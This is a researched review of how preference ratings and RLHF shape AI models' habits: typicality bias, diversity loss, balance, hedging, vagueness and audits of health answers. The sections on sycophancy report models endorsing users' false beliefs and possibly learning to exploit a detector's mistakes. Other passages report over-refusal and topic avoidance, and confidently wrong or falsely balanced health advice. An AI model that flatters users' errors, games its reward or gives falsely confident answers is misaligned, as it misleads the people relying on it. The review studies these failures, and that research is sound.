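Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that part of the problem is in the ratings. They propose that raters have a typicality bias, meaning that they prefer familiar, predictable text to equally good alternatives. Psychologists have long reported that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge statements as truer when they are easy to process. If raters of AI answers behave similarly, even a reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would learn to favour conventional text.

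*Verbalized Sampling* represents the reward as

r(answer) = usefulness(answer) + α × log ref(answer) + noise

so that a positive α means raters favour text that the reference model finds probable. To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the more predictable response in each pair received the higher helpfulness rating. Two large base models, which had been through no assistant training, supplied the measure of predictability, the average log-probability per token. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

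Suppose two equally useful answers differ by 0.4 in log-probability per token, so a typical token in one is about 1.5 times as probable as in the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, with an α of 0.57, about 56% of raters would choose the more predictable answer, a slight preference that training can enlarge.

Even when two responses are equally correct, however, the more predictable one may be clearer, better organised or more complete, which would give raters good reason to find it more helpful. The estimate of α therefore probably combines a preference for familiar text with some legitimate preference for good writing, in unknown proportions.

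Substituting this reward into the policy formula gives

policy(answer) ∝ ref(answer)^(1 + α/β) × exp(usefulness(answer) / β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Among equally useful answers the last factor is constant, and what remains is the reference probability raised to a power above one. Take three equally useful answers with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and let α be twice β, so that the power is three. The cubes are 0.216, 0.027 and 0.001. Dividing each by their sum gives about 0.89, 0.11 and 0.004. An answer that one user in ten would have received now reaches about one in 240.

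The measured α can't be used directly in this formula, because the researchers estimated it from the average log-probability per token and the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. At β = 0.1, an α of 0.57 appears to give a power of 6.7, which may be reasonable for a one-token answer. For a 100-token answer, the equivalent power is about 1.06. This could still matter, because the probabilities of long answers differ so widely. In the example with a gap of 0.4 per token, this power multiplies the odds in favour of the more predictable answer by about ten.

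### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy, also called Verbalized Sampling, that requires no retraining. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities instead of asking for one joke. They reason that a narrowed model answers a request for one joke with the most typical joke, but answers a request for a distribution with something closer to the range of jokes it learned before RLHF.

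They tested the idea on models from several companies, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. For each of 100 poems, stories and joke topics, a method had to produce 30 texts. The diversity score was 100% minus the average similarity between pairs of texts, as measured by a separate model that represents meaning as numbers. The study also compared the method with a simpler request for a list without probabilities:

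| Task | One text per request | A list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |

Human raters also judged the texts to be more varied. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), the average for poems rose from 1.90 with single requests to 2.07 with a list and 2.39 with a list and probabilities. For jokes, the averages were 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01, so nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a list. Across the creative writing experiments, the method increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over single requests and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. The basic form lowered quality somewhat, especially in smaller models, but a version that told the model to think step by step before answering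 improved both quality and diversity in larger models.

Verbalized Sampling also helped outside creative writing. In simulated conversations about giving to charity, models that used it donated amounts closer to those of real participants. When GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 competition mathematics questions for training Qwen2.5-7B, the smaller model's average accuracy on three tests rose from 27.2% to 32.7% with questions from Verbalized Sampling, but fell to 26.1% with questions requested individually.

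Other researchers found less benefit from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all the answers to a question. With one form of the prompt and up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% with Verbalized Sampling. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively. The study left Verbalized Sampling out of its main experiments because it performed about the same as the plain request or slightly worse.

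The success of a prompt is also little evidence of why the model lost diversity, because a request for several answers could restore it whether raters, example answers or the training algorithm had caused the loss. It does suggest that much of the diversity survives training and that users can get it back if they know to ask.

### When training strengthens a habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general condition for a habit to grow during training. They apply it to sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed. For a habit that an answer either has or lacks, the policy formula gives

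new share = s × m₁ / (s × m₁ + (1 − s) × m₀)

where s is the share of the reference model's answers that have the habit. The term m₁ is the average of exp(r / β) among answers with the habit, and m₀ is the average among the others. The habit grows exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. If 30% of the reference model's answers contain a needless caveat and m₁ is twice m₀, the share rises to 46%. If only 1% contain one, it rises to about 2%. A habit that the reference model almost never shows therefore has little room to grow unless the reward difference is large.

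When training is weak, only average rewards matter, and a habit becomes more common if answers that have it score higher on average. Strong training gives more weight to the very highest scores, so it can increase a habit that weak training would reduce. Suppose direct answers all score 0, a tenth of hedged answers score 1, and the other hedged answers score −0.3. Hedged answers score lower on average, and under weaker training (β = 1) they become slightly rarer. Under stronger training (β = 0.1), the high-scoring hedged answers become so much more common that nearly all of the trained model's answers are hedged. This could happen if raters dislike most hedging but rate it very highly when it is well judged.

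Shapira and colleagues then show that the average reward depends on the average log-odds with which raters prefer an answer with the habit to one without it. A majority preference for the habit in most comparisons is not enough to make the average reward favor it. If raters prefer the hedged answer 55:45 in nine of ten comparisons but the direct one 95:5 in the other, the average log-odds favor the direct answer, and so does the average reward. This result assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices. Where it fits badly, the link holds only if the raters' bias is larger than the error.

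To test their theory, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous one. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average than the corrections. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where endorsing answers had scored higher and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. A model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than its predecessor.

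The mathematical condition covers any habit that can be scored in a single answer, so it applies directly to false balance, reflexive hedging, deference to consensus and topic avoidance. The 30–40% figure can't be extended to them, because it comes from prompts that contain a user's mistake, and a reward model that favours agreement might not reward caveats or evasions. To predict whether RLHF strengthens one of these habits, a researcher would have to compare the rewards of answers with and without it on the relevant questions.

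Homogenised framing needs a different approach, because a single answer can't be homogenised. A researcher could define the habit as a particular choice, such as leading with the cost of the stadium, and use the condition to predict whether that choice becomes more common. Whether the answers as a whole become more uniform depends on which choices become more common. If a model mostly led with cost and training favours leading with traffic, the two framings might end up closer to an even split.

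Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false belief. They prove that a penalty of the right size stops this habit from growing while changing the trained policy as little as possible. In practice, a developer would need a reliable detector of the habit, and the trained model might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Reflexive hedging would be particularly difficult to detect, because that requires knowing how uncertain each claim really is.

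### Do model judges learn to prefer predictable text?

Since many raters are now models, post-training (the stages that turn a base model into an assistant) could in principle create a loop. If it made a model's writing more predictable and also taught the model to reward predictable writing, each generation of raters would push the next generation of models to write still more predictably. Nik Khah and Bahreini looked for this loop in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (September 2026) and found little sign of it.

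They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates example answers. In direct preference optimization, it learns from ranked pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Models from every stage wrote very short stories, and each model judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family.

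The writing did become more predictable. Stories from the trained OLMo-2 models were 7–9% less surprising per token, and those from the trained Zephyr models 24–25% less, as measured by a base model from the other family. But almost all of this change was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before the models had learned from any ranked pairs. Raters' preferences therefore can't explain most of the narrowing in these two families, although the people who wrote or chose the example answers may have had similar tastes.

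When asked which story was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. With only ten story prompts, the data can't rule out growth of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. Training did strengthen some other habits. When the question was which story was more creative, length influenced trained judges more in both families, and the order of the stories had more influence at the end of training than at the start. One Zephyr judge chose a scrambled version of a story as more creative 87% of the time.

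Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether training adds a preference for predictable text, not whether human raters already have one. Their results are compatible with a typicality bias in people, and the OLMo-2 base judge slightly preferred the predictable story before any training. They also tried and failed to build pairs of stories that were equal in quality and differed only in predictability. Adding randomness made the stories less predictable but broke some of them, and the two researchers, reading blind, preferred the more predictable story in six of eight pairs. This strengthens the doubt about the HelpSteer estimate, because predictability and quality are hard to separate even when researchers try.

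### Models can also be too diverse

A second study from September 2026 challenges the idea that trained models are always too uniform. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compare models with people using a collision ratio. This is the chance that two of a model's answers to the same prompt match, divided by the same chance for two people's answers. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the people, and a ratio of 2 means it offers half as many effective choices. For computer programs, which almost never match exactly, they use average similarity instead.

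The study tested four small models that had already been trained to follow instructions. On three large opinion surveys, three of the models were too uniform, with typical ratios from 1.6 to 2.9, where 1 is the human level. The fourth was close to the human level. On programming problems, two models were too uniform and two were too diverse, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. The study then fine-tuned the models on real human answers. On the surveys, all four came within 10% of the human level after about 3,000 examples, although the fourth model first became much too uniform. On the programming problems, the typical ratios moved towards 1, whether they had started above or below it.

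Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap in matching probability can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A model that learns to imitate people closely must therefore become about as varied as they are. But this applies to supervised fine-tuning, where the target is the human distribution. RLHF trains the model toward the policy that the reward and β define. If that policy gives 88% of users the answer that 55% of raters preferred, more comparisons will only bring the model closer to 88%.

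Earlier experiments with RLHF also gave mixed results. According to Skobelev and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues (2024) found less varied output after RLHF when models summarised texts, but no meaningful difference when they followed instructions. Skobelev and colleagues also cite Karouzos and colleagues (2026), who found that some models lost most of their diversity during supervised fine-tuning and others during direct preference optimization.

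## Rating studies: which habits people and reward models prefer

Training on ratings can amplify a preference only if the ratings contain it. Researchers have measured some of these preferences directly by asking people or reward models to judge answers that differ in balance, certainty or vagueness. The results vary by habit, and sometimes between people and reward models.

### Balance on questions of value

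In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) recruited 7,434 people in the United States to rate answers on 20 contested policy issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. The ten questions on each issue came from Reddit posts and ranged from neutral to strongly slanted. Five models answered every question in their usual way. The researchers also instructed one of them, GPT 5.4, to write three other answers: one for each side of the issue, and a balanced answer with a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement.

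Each participant stated a position on four of the issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model wrote it or how the researchers prompted the model. The main measure was agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). The table gives the average scores from people on the more conservative and more liberal sides of each issue. The last column is the total score an answer would get from 50 people on each side.

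| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Total from 50 + 50 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 68.5 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 67 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 66 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 65.5 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 64.5 |
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 61 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 61 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 60.5 |

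Raters on each side score the answer that agrees with them highest, but the balanced answer gets the highest total. Compared with a one-sided answer, the balanced one scores 0.06 lower with each rater who agreed with the one-sided answer and about 0.21 higher with each rater who didn't. A one-sided answer would get the highest total only if more than about 78% of raters agreed with it. A reward model trained on the pooled scores of a politically mixed group would therefore favour balanced answers, even though few of the raters might rank them first.

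The balanced answer's lead over Claude's default answer is much smaller, at 1.5 points out of 100. Assistants that already avoid taking sides would therefore gain little approval by giving each side its own paragraph, though strong training can enlarge even a small advantage.

Paired comparisons might also produce a weaker preference for balance than these scores do. If every rater always picked the answer they liked better, conservatives would choose the conservative answer over the balanced one and liberals would choose the balanced one. The vote would be tied because conservatives' slight preference would count as much as liberals' strong one. Real choices are noisier. If 60% of conservatives picked their own side's answer and 80% of liberals picked the balanced one, the balanced answer would win 60% of the comparisons. These percentages are invented, since each participant saw only one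 answer per issue.

The loss of approval also varied widely by issue. Balanced answers lowered approval by less than 10% on average, but by 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute such losses to people who object to any mention of the other side. Agreement that the answer was fair fell much less, by no more than 2% on average, when a balanced answer replaced one that took the participant's side. Developers may therefore get more balanced answers by asking raters which answer is fairer than by asking which they approve of.

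### Complaints about both-sidesism

Participants also explained what they liked or disliked, and a language model sorted their comments using a list of common reasons. Very low scores went to 4% of balanced answers, compared with 7% of default answers and 14% of one-sided ones. A tenth of the comments on the low-scoring balanced answers complained of false balance, or about one balanced answer in 250. The true number of complaints may be higher, because the researchers did not sort comments on answers with middling scores.

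Some of these complaints concern values more than evidence. One participant rejected a balanced answer with the comment "There is no place for school vouchers, period." This participant thought the opposing position was wrong and didn't want to read it, which is different from noticing that an answer misrepresents the research on vouchers.

Stray and colleagues argue that balance is good for society as well as popular. They say the purpose of neutrality is to keep both sides' trust, as it is for a mediator in a conflict, and that one source everyone trusts is better than rival sources trusted by hostile groups. They also draw on John Stuart Mill's argument that people should meet opposing views in their most persuasive form, and on John Rawls's idea of choosing rules without knowing one's own place in society, which would give people reason to want both sides treated equally.

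They turn this into a test of neutrality that uses each side's average approval, s₁ and s₂. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. Among the answers on the frontier, the neutral one is the answer with the smallest gap between the sides:

neutral answer = the answer on the Pareto frontier with the smallest |s₁ − s₂|

Of the eight kinds of answer, the balanced one passed this test on 60% of the issues, and no other kind passed on more than 15%. Unlike a pooled average, the test requires separate scores for each side. An answer with scores of 0.90 and 0.47 would have the same total as the balanced answer, but the large gap would count against it.

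Stray and colleagues reject an alternative definition of neutrality, under which an assistant never changes anyone's mind, because such an assistant would have to hide the facts most likely to persuade people. They also address the objection that equal treatment protects the status quo when one side has more power. They reply that equal approval gives a minority as much weight as the majority, and that people often disagree about which side is the powerful one. These are reasonable grounds for wanting balance on questions of value, where raters who approve of it may simply be recognising a good answer.

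### Balance on questions of fact

The researchers chose issues on which people disagree about values. For example, they asked participants whether they favour a carbon tax, not whether the climate is changing. The results therefore don't show that raters reward false balance, which means presenting a question as open when the evidence has settled it.

The same arithmetic could apply to facts, but only when raters disagree about them. Suppose raters scored answers about homeopathy as they did answers on the political issues, with the accurate answer in place of the liberal one. If 60% of raters accepted the evidence against homeopathy, the accurate answer would average 0.64 and the balanced answer 0.69, so training would favour false balance. If 90% accepted it, the accurate answer would average 0.72 and the balanced answer 0.69, so training would favour accuracy. The result would depend on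 how many raters were misinformed, regardless of what the trials had found. However, people may react differently to being corrected on a fact than to reading the other side of a moral dispute, and no one has shown that the political scores carry over.

Stray and colleagues are more hopeful because they expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push answers towards accuracy. They say this needs testing. It should work when at least one side can recognise the misleading claim. But participants could mark down an answer they disliked without checking its facts, and people who share a false belief have no reason to object when an answer repeats it.

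Two experiments with a news chatbot called Infobot come closer to a test on facts. Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, studied people with stronger and weaker beliefs in conspiracy theories. According to PsyPost's *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*, Infobot showed users eight headlines about climate change. Four came from the scientific mainstream and supported climate action, and four offered alternative views, including arguments against climate action and claims that climate change is a hoax. An equal split between climate science and hoax claims is clearly false balance, although disagreement over climate policy can be a legitimate dispute about values.

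The first study compared 84 people who had a stronger general belief in conspiracy theories with 93 who had a weaker one. The second compared 23 people with stronger conspiracy beliefs about climate change with 35 who had weaker ones. Dubey and colleagues report that both groups, even the people who mostly rejected conspiracy theories, responded positively to the balanced chatbot, which gave alternative views equal space.

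This is some evidence that people tolerate false balance, but to show that they prefer it, participants would have to compare Infobot with a chatbot whose headlines reflected the weight of the evidence. Participants also judged a selection of news headlines, which may feel less like an endorsement of the hoax claims than a written answer that gives each side a paragraph. The second study was also small, with 58 people.

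### Words of uncertainty

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that answers containing "perhaps" or "I'm not sure" did poorly in models and data from before 2024, which suggests that raters don't like caution for its own sake. The study used an openly available reward model to score replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, statements expressing certainty 0.82, and statements expressing uncertainty −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the plain and uncertain averages would give the plain statement a 99.7% chance of being preferred.

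The raters whose choices trained this reward model had a much weaker preference for plain texts over uncertain ones. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 4.47% of the texts they chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. In direct comparisons, raters preferred uncertain texts 9% less often than plain ones. The training data included summaries and long conversations as well as factual questions, so the two measurements aren't strictly comparable. Still, the difference suggests a reward model can learn a heavy penalty from a weak pattern in its data, before anyone uses it to train a language model.

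Raters may have rejected the uncertain texts because more of them were wrong. When Zhou and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to nine language models, answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, and answers that expressed uncertainty were right 32% of the time. If the texts in the preference data followed a similar pattern, raters who preferred correct answers would have rejected more of the uncertain ones even if they had no opinion about the wording. The counts in the preference data can't distinguish a dislike of uncertain wording from a preference for correct answers.

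The capital-city questions isolate the wording better, but they have settled answers. If a model knows the capital of Mauritania, the caveat in "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" is needless, and a low score would discourage reflexive hedging. But a reward model that penalises the phrase everywhere also discourages it in medical answers that really are uncertain. The evidence suggests that raters and reward models encourage too little of this kind of hedging, contrary to the common complaint that assistants hedge everything.

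The trained models fit this account. When Zhou and colleagues prompted models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families to indicate their confidence, the base models used more expressions of uncertainty than of certainty, while the models trained with RLHF did the reverse. The comparison can't isolate the effect of ratings, because the RLHF models had also received other training that the base models had not.

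Zhou and colleagues also tested how people use such phrases. Participants in a trivia game decided whether to rely on an assistant's answers or look them up. About 90% relied on answers stated plainly, nearly the same share as for answers marked as certain, while about 90% chose to look up an answer marked as uncertain. A model that drops its caveats therefore sounds confident even without expressions of certainty.

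In longer versions of the game, participants played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had chosen well. For one group, Marvin expressed doubt about five correct answers early on. These participants made the right choice 66% of the time during the faulty rounds, but recovered to 98% once Marvin's wording became reliable. Another group saw five confident but wrong answers. They scored 76% during the faulty rounds and only 86% afterwards. Misplaced confidence did less damage than needless doubt at first, but the damage lasted longer. Each group began with only 25 people. Most users of real assistants also don't get feedback after every answer, so their trust may recover more slowly or not at all.

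Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) warn in *BiasReducer* that reward models may score a more confident answer higher even when it is less correct. They adjust a reward model's last layer so that its scores depend less on features such as length and confidence, without retraining the whole model. Combining several adjustments raised accuracy on three tests of bias by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points across five reward models. These gains combine corrections for different features, so they don't measure how much the reward models had penalised hedged answers.

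### Vague answers

Vagueness is a different way of avoiding commitment, and reward models seem to favor it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) defines a vague answer as one that makes many broad statements instead of a few specific ones. Its example is "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." The sentence expresses no doubt, but it covers several topics without explaining any of them.

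To isolate the effect of vagueness, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to make it broader and shallower. They then had it make the vague version concrete again at about the same length. Raters compared the two rewrites, so both had any traces of machine editing. The test used 100 questions about research on language technology, for which readers would normally want detail.

Reward models picked the vague answer about 61% of the time, much more often than human labellers did, and disagreed with the majority of labellers on more than half of the questions. Commercial models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also favoured vague answers more than the labellers did.

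Because the questions required specialist knowledge, the human labels in this comparison came from only three people, all of them researchers on the study who knew what they were looking for. Their agreement was high, at about 86%, but ordinary raters who know little about the subject might find a broad overview more impressive and harder to fault.

The reward models' apparent preference for vagueness may also partly be a preference for structure or for the appearance of completeness. In one example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the vague answer works through a series of labelled topics, from "Data Utilization" to "Ongoing Challenges", whereas the specific answer is continuous prose. In a separate test of structure, the same reward models chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time.

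Developers can reduce the preference for vague answers whatever its source. Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote vague versions of rejected answers and added about 1,000 training comparisons in which these lost to the answers raters had chosen. After training on these pairs, the reward models chose vague answers about 30 percentage points less often, and their disagreement with the human labels fell by about 23 points. Scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. This correction is more promising than penalising words of uncertainty, because a specific answer can still say "probably" when the evidence is inconclusive.

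There is less evidence on the other kinds of hedging. People generally approved of the balanced political answers, which closed with a sentence similar to "there are many views", but the researchers didn't test that sentence separately from the two paragraphs before it. The five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested did not include standard disclaimers, such as advice to consult a professional.

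### Refusals, deflections and majority views

The political ratings offer only indirect evidence about topic avoidance. Some people who liked an answer praised it for addressing a sensitive question instead of refusing. They gave this reason in 16% of the comments on well-liked default and balanced answers and 24% of those on well-liked one-sided answers. Some also praised answers for taking a clear and reasoned position (20% for default answers, 26% for one-sided answers and 9% for balanced ones). These comments suggest that at least some raters value engagement, but they come only from people who liked the answer. None of the eight kinds of answer that Stray and colleagues commissioned was a deliberate refusal or deflection, so the scores can't show how much approval such an answer would lose.

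A single rater may also judge the same deflection differently on different days. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In one case, a user asked whether Kanye West is a good role model and the assistant gave a neutral reply. The same person scored that reply 87 out of 100 one time and 54 another. They suggest that the rater saw it once as properly balanced and once as evasive. If so, the rater had no fixed preference for or against neutrality, and clearer instructions about what to look for might have changed the score.

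Such reversals were fairly common in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies. In 136 (20%) of 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges rated by the same person, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. The researchers examined 44 of these cases in which the question and reply were exactly the same. They attributed 57% to raters having no real preference and 32% to raters forming a preference on the spot. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to a routine reply to "Hello".

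These errors may not cancel out over many ratings, as random errors largely would, because inconsistent raters can lean in one direction. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were, and less consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than more consistent ones. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of the requests.

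These verdicts concern users' requests, not the assistant's replies, so they don't show whether raters like refusals. They could still affect topic avoidance, because developers must decide which requests are harmful before training a model to refuse them. Removing the inconsistent raters raised the average harm rating, so a model trained on the remaining labels might well refuse more often. That would be an improvement only if the stricter raters were right.

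There are reasons to doubt that they always are. A person who scores nearly every request close to 100 will appear both strict and consistent, because their ratings have little room to vary. This ceiling could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering raters in this way would produce a better reward model.

Measuring whether raters favour deference to consensus requires another comparison. In the case of the medical guideline and the two new trials, raters would have to choose between an answer that repeats the guideline and one that weighs the trials, and an expert would have to judge which answer was better. The political study only compared answers for opposing camps. Neither camp's view was an official position, and the researchers deliberately chose issues on which no consensus exists, so the study does not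 estimate how strongly raters favour a majority view.

### A preference of two or three points

Raters can have preferences too small for them to notice. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether such a preference could explain why assistants overuse certain words. They first had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts, one from before training on human preferences and one from after. The later version used some words far more often, such as the verb "underscore", which rose from about 4 to 125 occurrences per million words.

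The researchers then created 30 pairs of abstracts, each about 105 words long. Both abstracts in a pair covered the same study, but one contained many more of the favoured words. The researchers recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because technology companies often recruit raters there. After they excluded people who failed attention checks or answered too quickly, 4,039 ratings remained. Participants chose the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

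Under the RLHF policy formula, if the two abstracts start out equally likely, this split would give the favoured one a 72% share at β = 0.1 and 87% at β = 0.05. A preference that appears in only about one extra choice in twenty could become a noticeable habit. The same could happen with raters' possible preference for familiar text.

However, the experiment is weaker evidence for the preference than its main test suggests. That test put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance below 1%, but it treated every rating as independent, even though the same people rated many pairs and all the ratings concerned the same 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gave the same 52.4%, which they report as highly significant, but their statistic compares that figure with zero rather than with 50%, the value that would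 mean no preference. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a plausible range of roughly 49% to 56%, so the true preference could be several points or none.

The preference also varied with the words involved. Participants chose the word-rich abstract 54.5% of the time when it did not contain "nuanced", but only 46.6% when it did. Juzek and Ward suspect that people had begun to recognise the word as a mark of AI writing and dislike it, though they noticed this pattern only after collecting the data. If they are right, raters can come to dislike a habit once it is common enough to spot in a single text.

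## Audits of what models say: balance, consensus, hedging and avoidance

Recent audits find that AI models rarely refuse to answer or openly hedge, and are often confidently wrong. The evidence on false balance is mixed. Researchers audit a model by scoring its answers to a set of questions, so the results depend heavily on which questions they choose.

### False balance in health answers

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots 50 health questions each, ten apiece on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts per subject rated the answers, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. They called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay reader to an ineffective treatment, or to harm, without professional guidance. Of the 250 answers, 49.6% were problematic (30% somewhat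 and 19.6% highly). The results appeared in BMJ Open in April 2026.

According to BMJ Group's press release for the journal, *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*, the raters scored accuracy and completeness and paid particular attention to false balance between scientific and unscientific claims. They found some, and Ticong (2026), in *Grok Had Highest Share of 'Highly Problematic' Health Answers in BMJ Open*, quotes the paper on "hedging language that provided false balance between scientific and non-scientific information". But the 49.6% also includes plain errors and omissions, so it isn't a rate of false balance.

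The choice of questions probably raised the figure. Tiller and colleagues designed them to push the chatbots towards misinformation, which they acknowledge may have overstated the problem. Some questions have a settled answer, such as "Does 5G cause cancer?" Others have a doubtful premise, such as "Which supplements are best for overall health?", and a chatbot that accepts the premise will list supplements. Open-ended questions produced 40 highly problematic answers out of 125, compared with 9 out of 125 for closed questions.

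The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, although ScienceAlert reports that about a quarter of their answers on these subjects were problematic. They did worst on nutrition and athletic performance, where there is less rigorous evidence. A two-sided answer is more often correct in such fields, and two experts' verdict on it is more open to dispute.

The audit also covered models that newer ones have since replaced, including ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0 and Grok 2 (Hedrih, 2026, *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*).

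### Sceptical users and settled science

Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, asked a narrower question, whether a model resorts to false balance when a user doubts settled science. The study used three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) and three subjects (climate change, vaccine safety and evolution). Some prompts asked about an established fact, and others presented a common myth as the user's own belief. Cheon kept the question fixed and varied the user's attitude from neutral through concerned and mildly sceptical to strongly sceptical.

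This produced 135,000 replies. A model judge scored each reply for false balance from 0 to 3. Cheon also measured how often the replies used phrases that assert the consensus, hedge, or present two sides as comparable.

The judge's scores for false balance stayed near zero for every model, whatever the user's attitude. On climate change, strong scepticism from the user roughly tripled Llama's rate of consensus-asserting phrases, from 0.066 to 0.185, while its hedging and false-balance phrases did not increase reliably. Qwen asserted the consensus somewhat more often, in a softer tone, and Mistral hardly changed. Users who expressed concern instead of doubt had almost no effect on any of the models. Because phrase counts can reflect style rather than substance, Cheon also had a separate judge compare pairs of Llama's replies. It picked the reply to the sceptic as more assertive in 63.6% of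 pairs.

The study's title refers mainly to Mistral. Cheon trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). In Llama and Qwen, the probes perfectly separated strongly sceptical prompts from neutral ones. In Mistral, the best probe was 72% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Cheon concludes that Mistral kept its position because it largely failed to detect the user's doubt. A test of answers alone would not distinguish Mistral from a model that detected the doubt and kept its position anyway. Cheon expects Mistral's steadiness to disappear under other conditions.

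The longer conversations only partly support this account. Over five turns of increasing scepticism about climate change, Mistral began to react, but by becoming more assertive (by 0.17 points). Qwen, which Cheon classes as actively robust, had the largest drop (0.22 points). The number of items was modest, and an experiment that altered Llama's activations to test for causation was inconclusive. The explanation is therefore less well supported than the behavioural finding.

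An average would also hide some signs of weakening. In the five-turn conversations, Llama's statements of fact became 0.38 points less assertive, while its rebuttals of myths became 0.50 points more assertive. In single replies about vaccines, strong scepticism slightly weakened Llama's rebuttals of myths, although it had strengthened them on climate change. Qwen showed no such reversal. A parent who already distrusts vaccines might therefore get a weaker correction from Llama than a neutral user would, even though neither reply contains false balance.

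The two audits are compatible. Climate change, vaccines and evolution are famous disputes, and the text that models learn from is full of rebuttals to the standard myths about them. It has fewer rebuttals of claims about stem-cell clinics or supplements. The chatbots that Tiller and colleagues tested also did relatively well on vaccines. False balance may therefore be rarest on the subjects people most often use to test for it. But the models Cheon tested are far smaller than the leading assistants, so Cheon's finding may not extend to those assistants.

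### When the consensus is weak or wrong

Llama's response to sceptics could be a form of deference to consensus. A user who doubts climate science gets more statements of what scientists have established, but phrase counts can't show whether the user also gets more of the evidence behind them. On these three subjects, deference would hardly affect accuracy, because a model that repeats the majority view reaches the same answer as one that weighs the evidence.

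To tell the two models apart, a researcher would need questions on which the consensus is weak, very recent or mistaken. Past mistakes would work poorly because the training data of any current model includes the corrections. For example, doctors long blamed stress for most stomach ulcers before they accepted that a bacterium causes many of them. A better test might be to give the model new or invented studies of varying quality that contradict a guideline, and check whether its answer changes more for strong studies than for weak ones.

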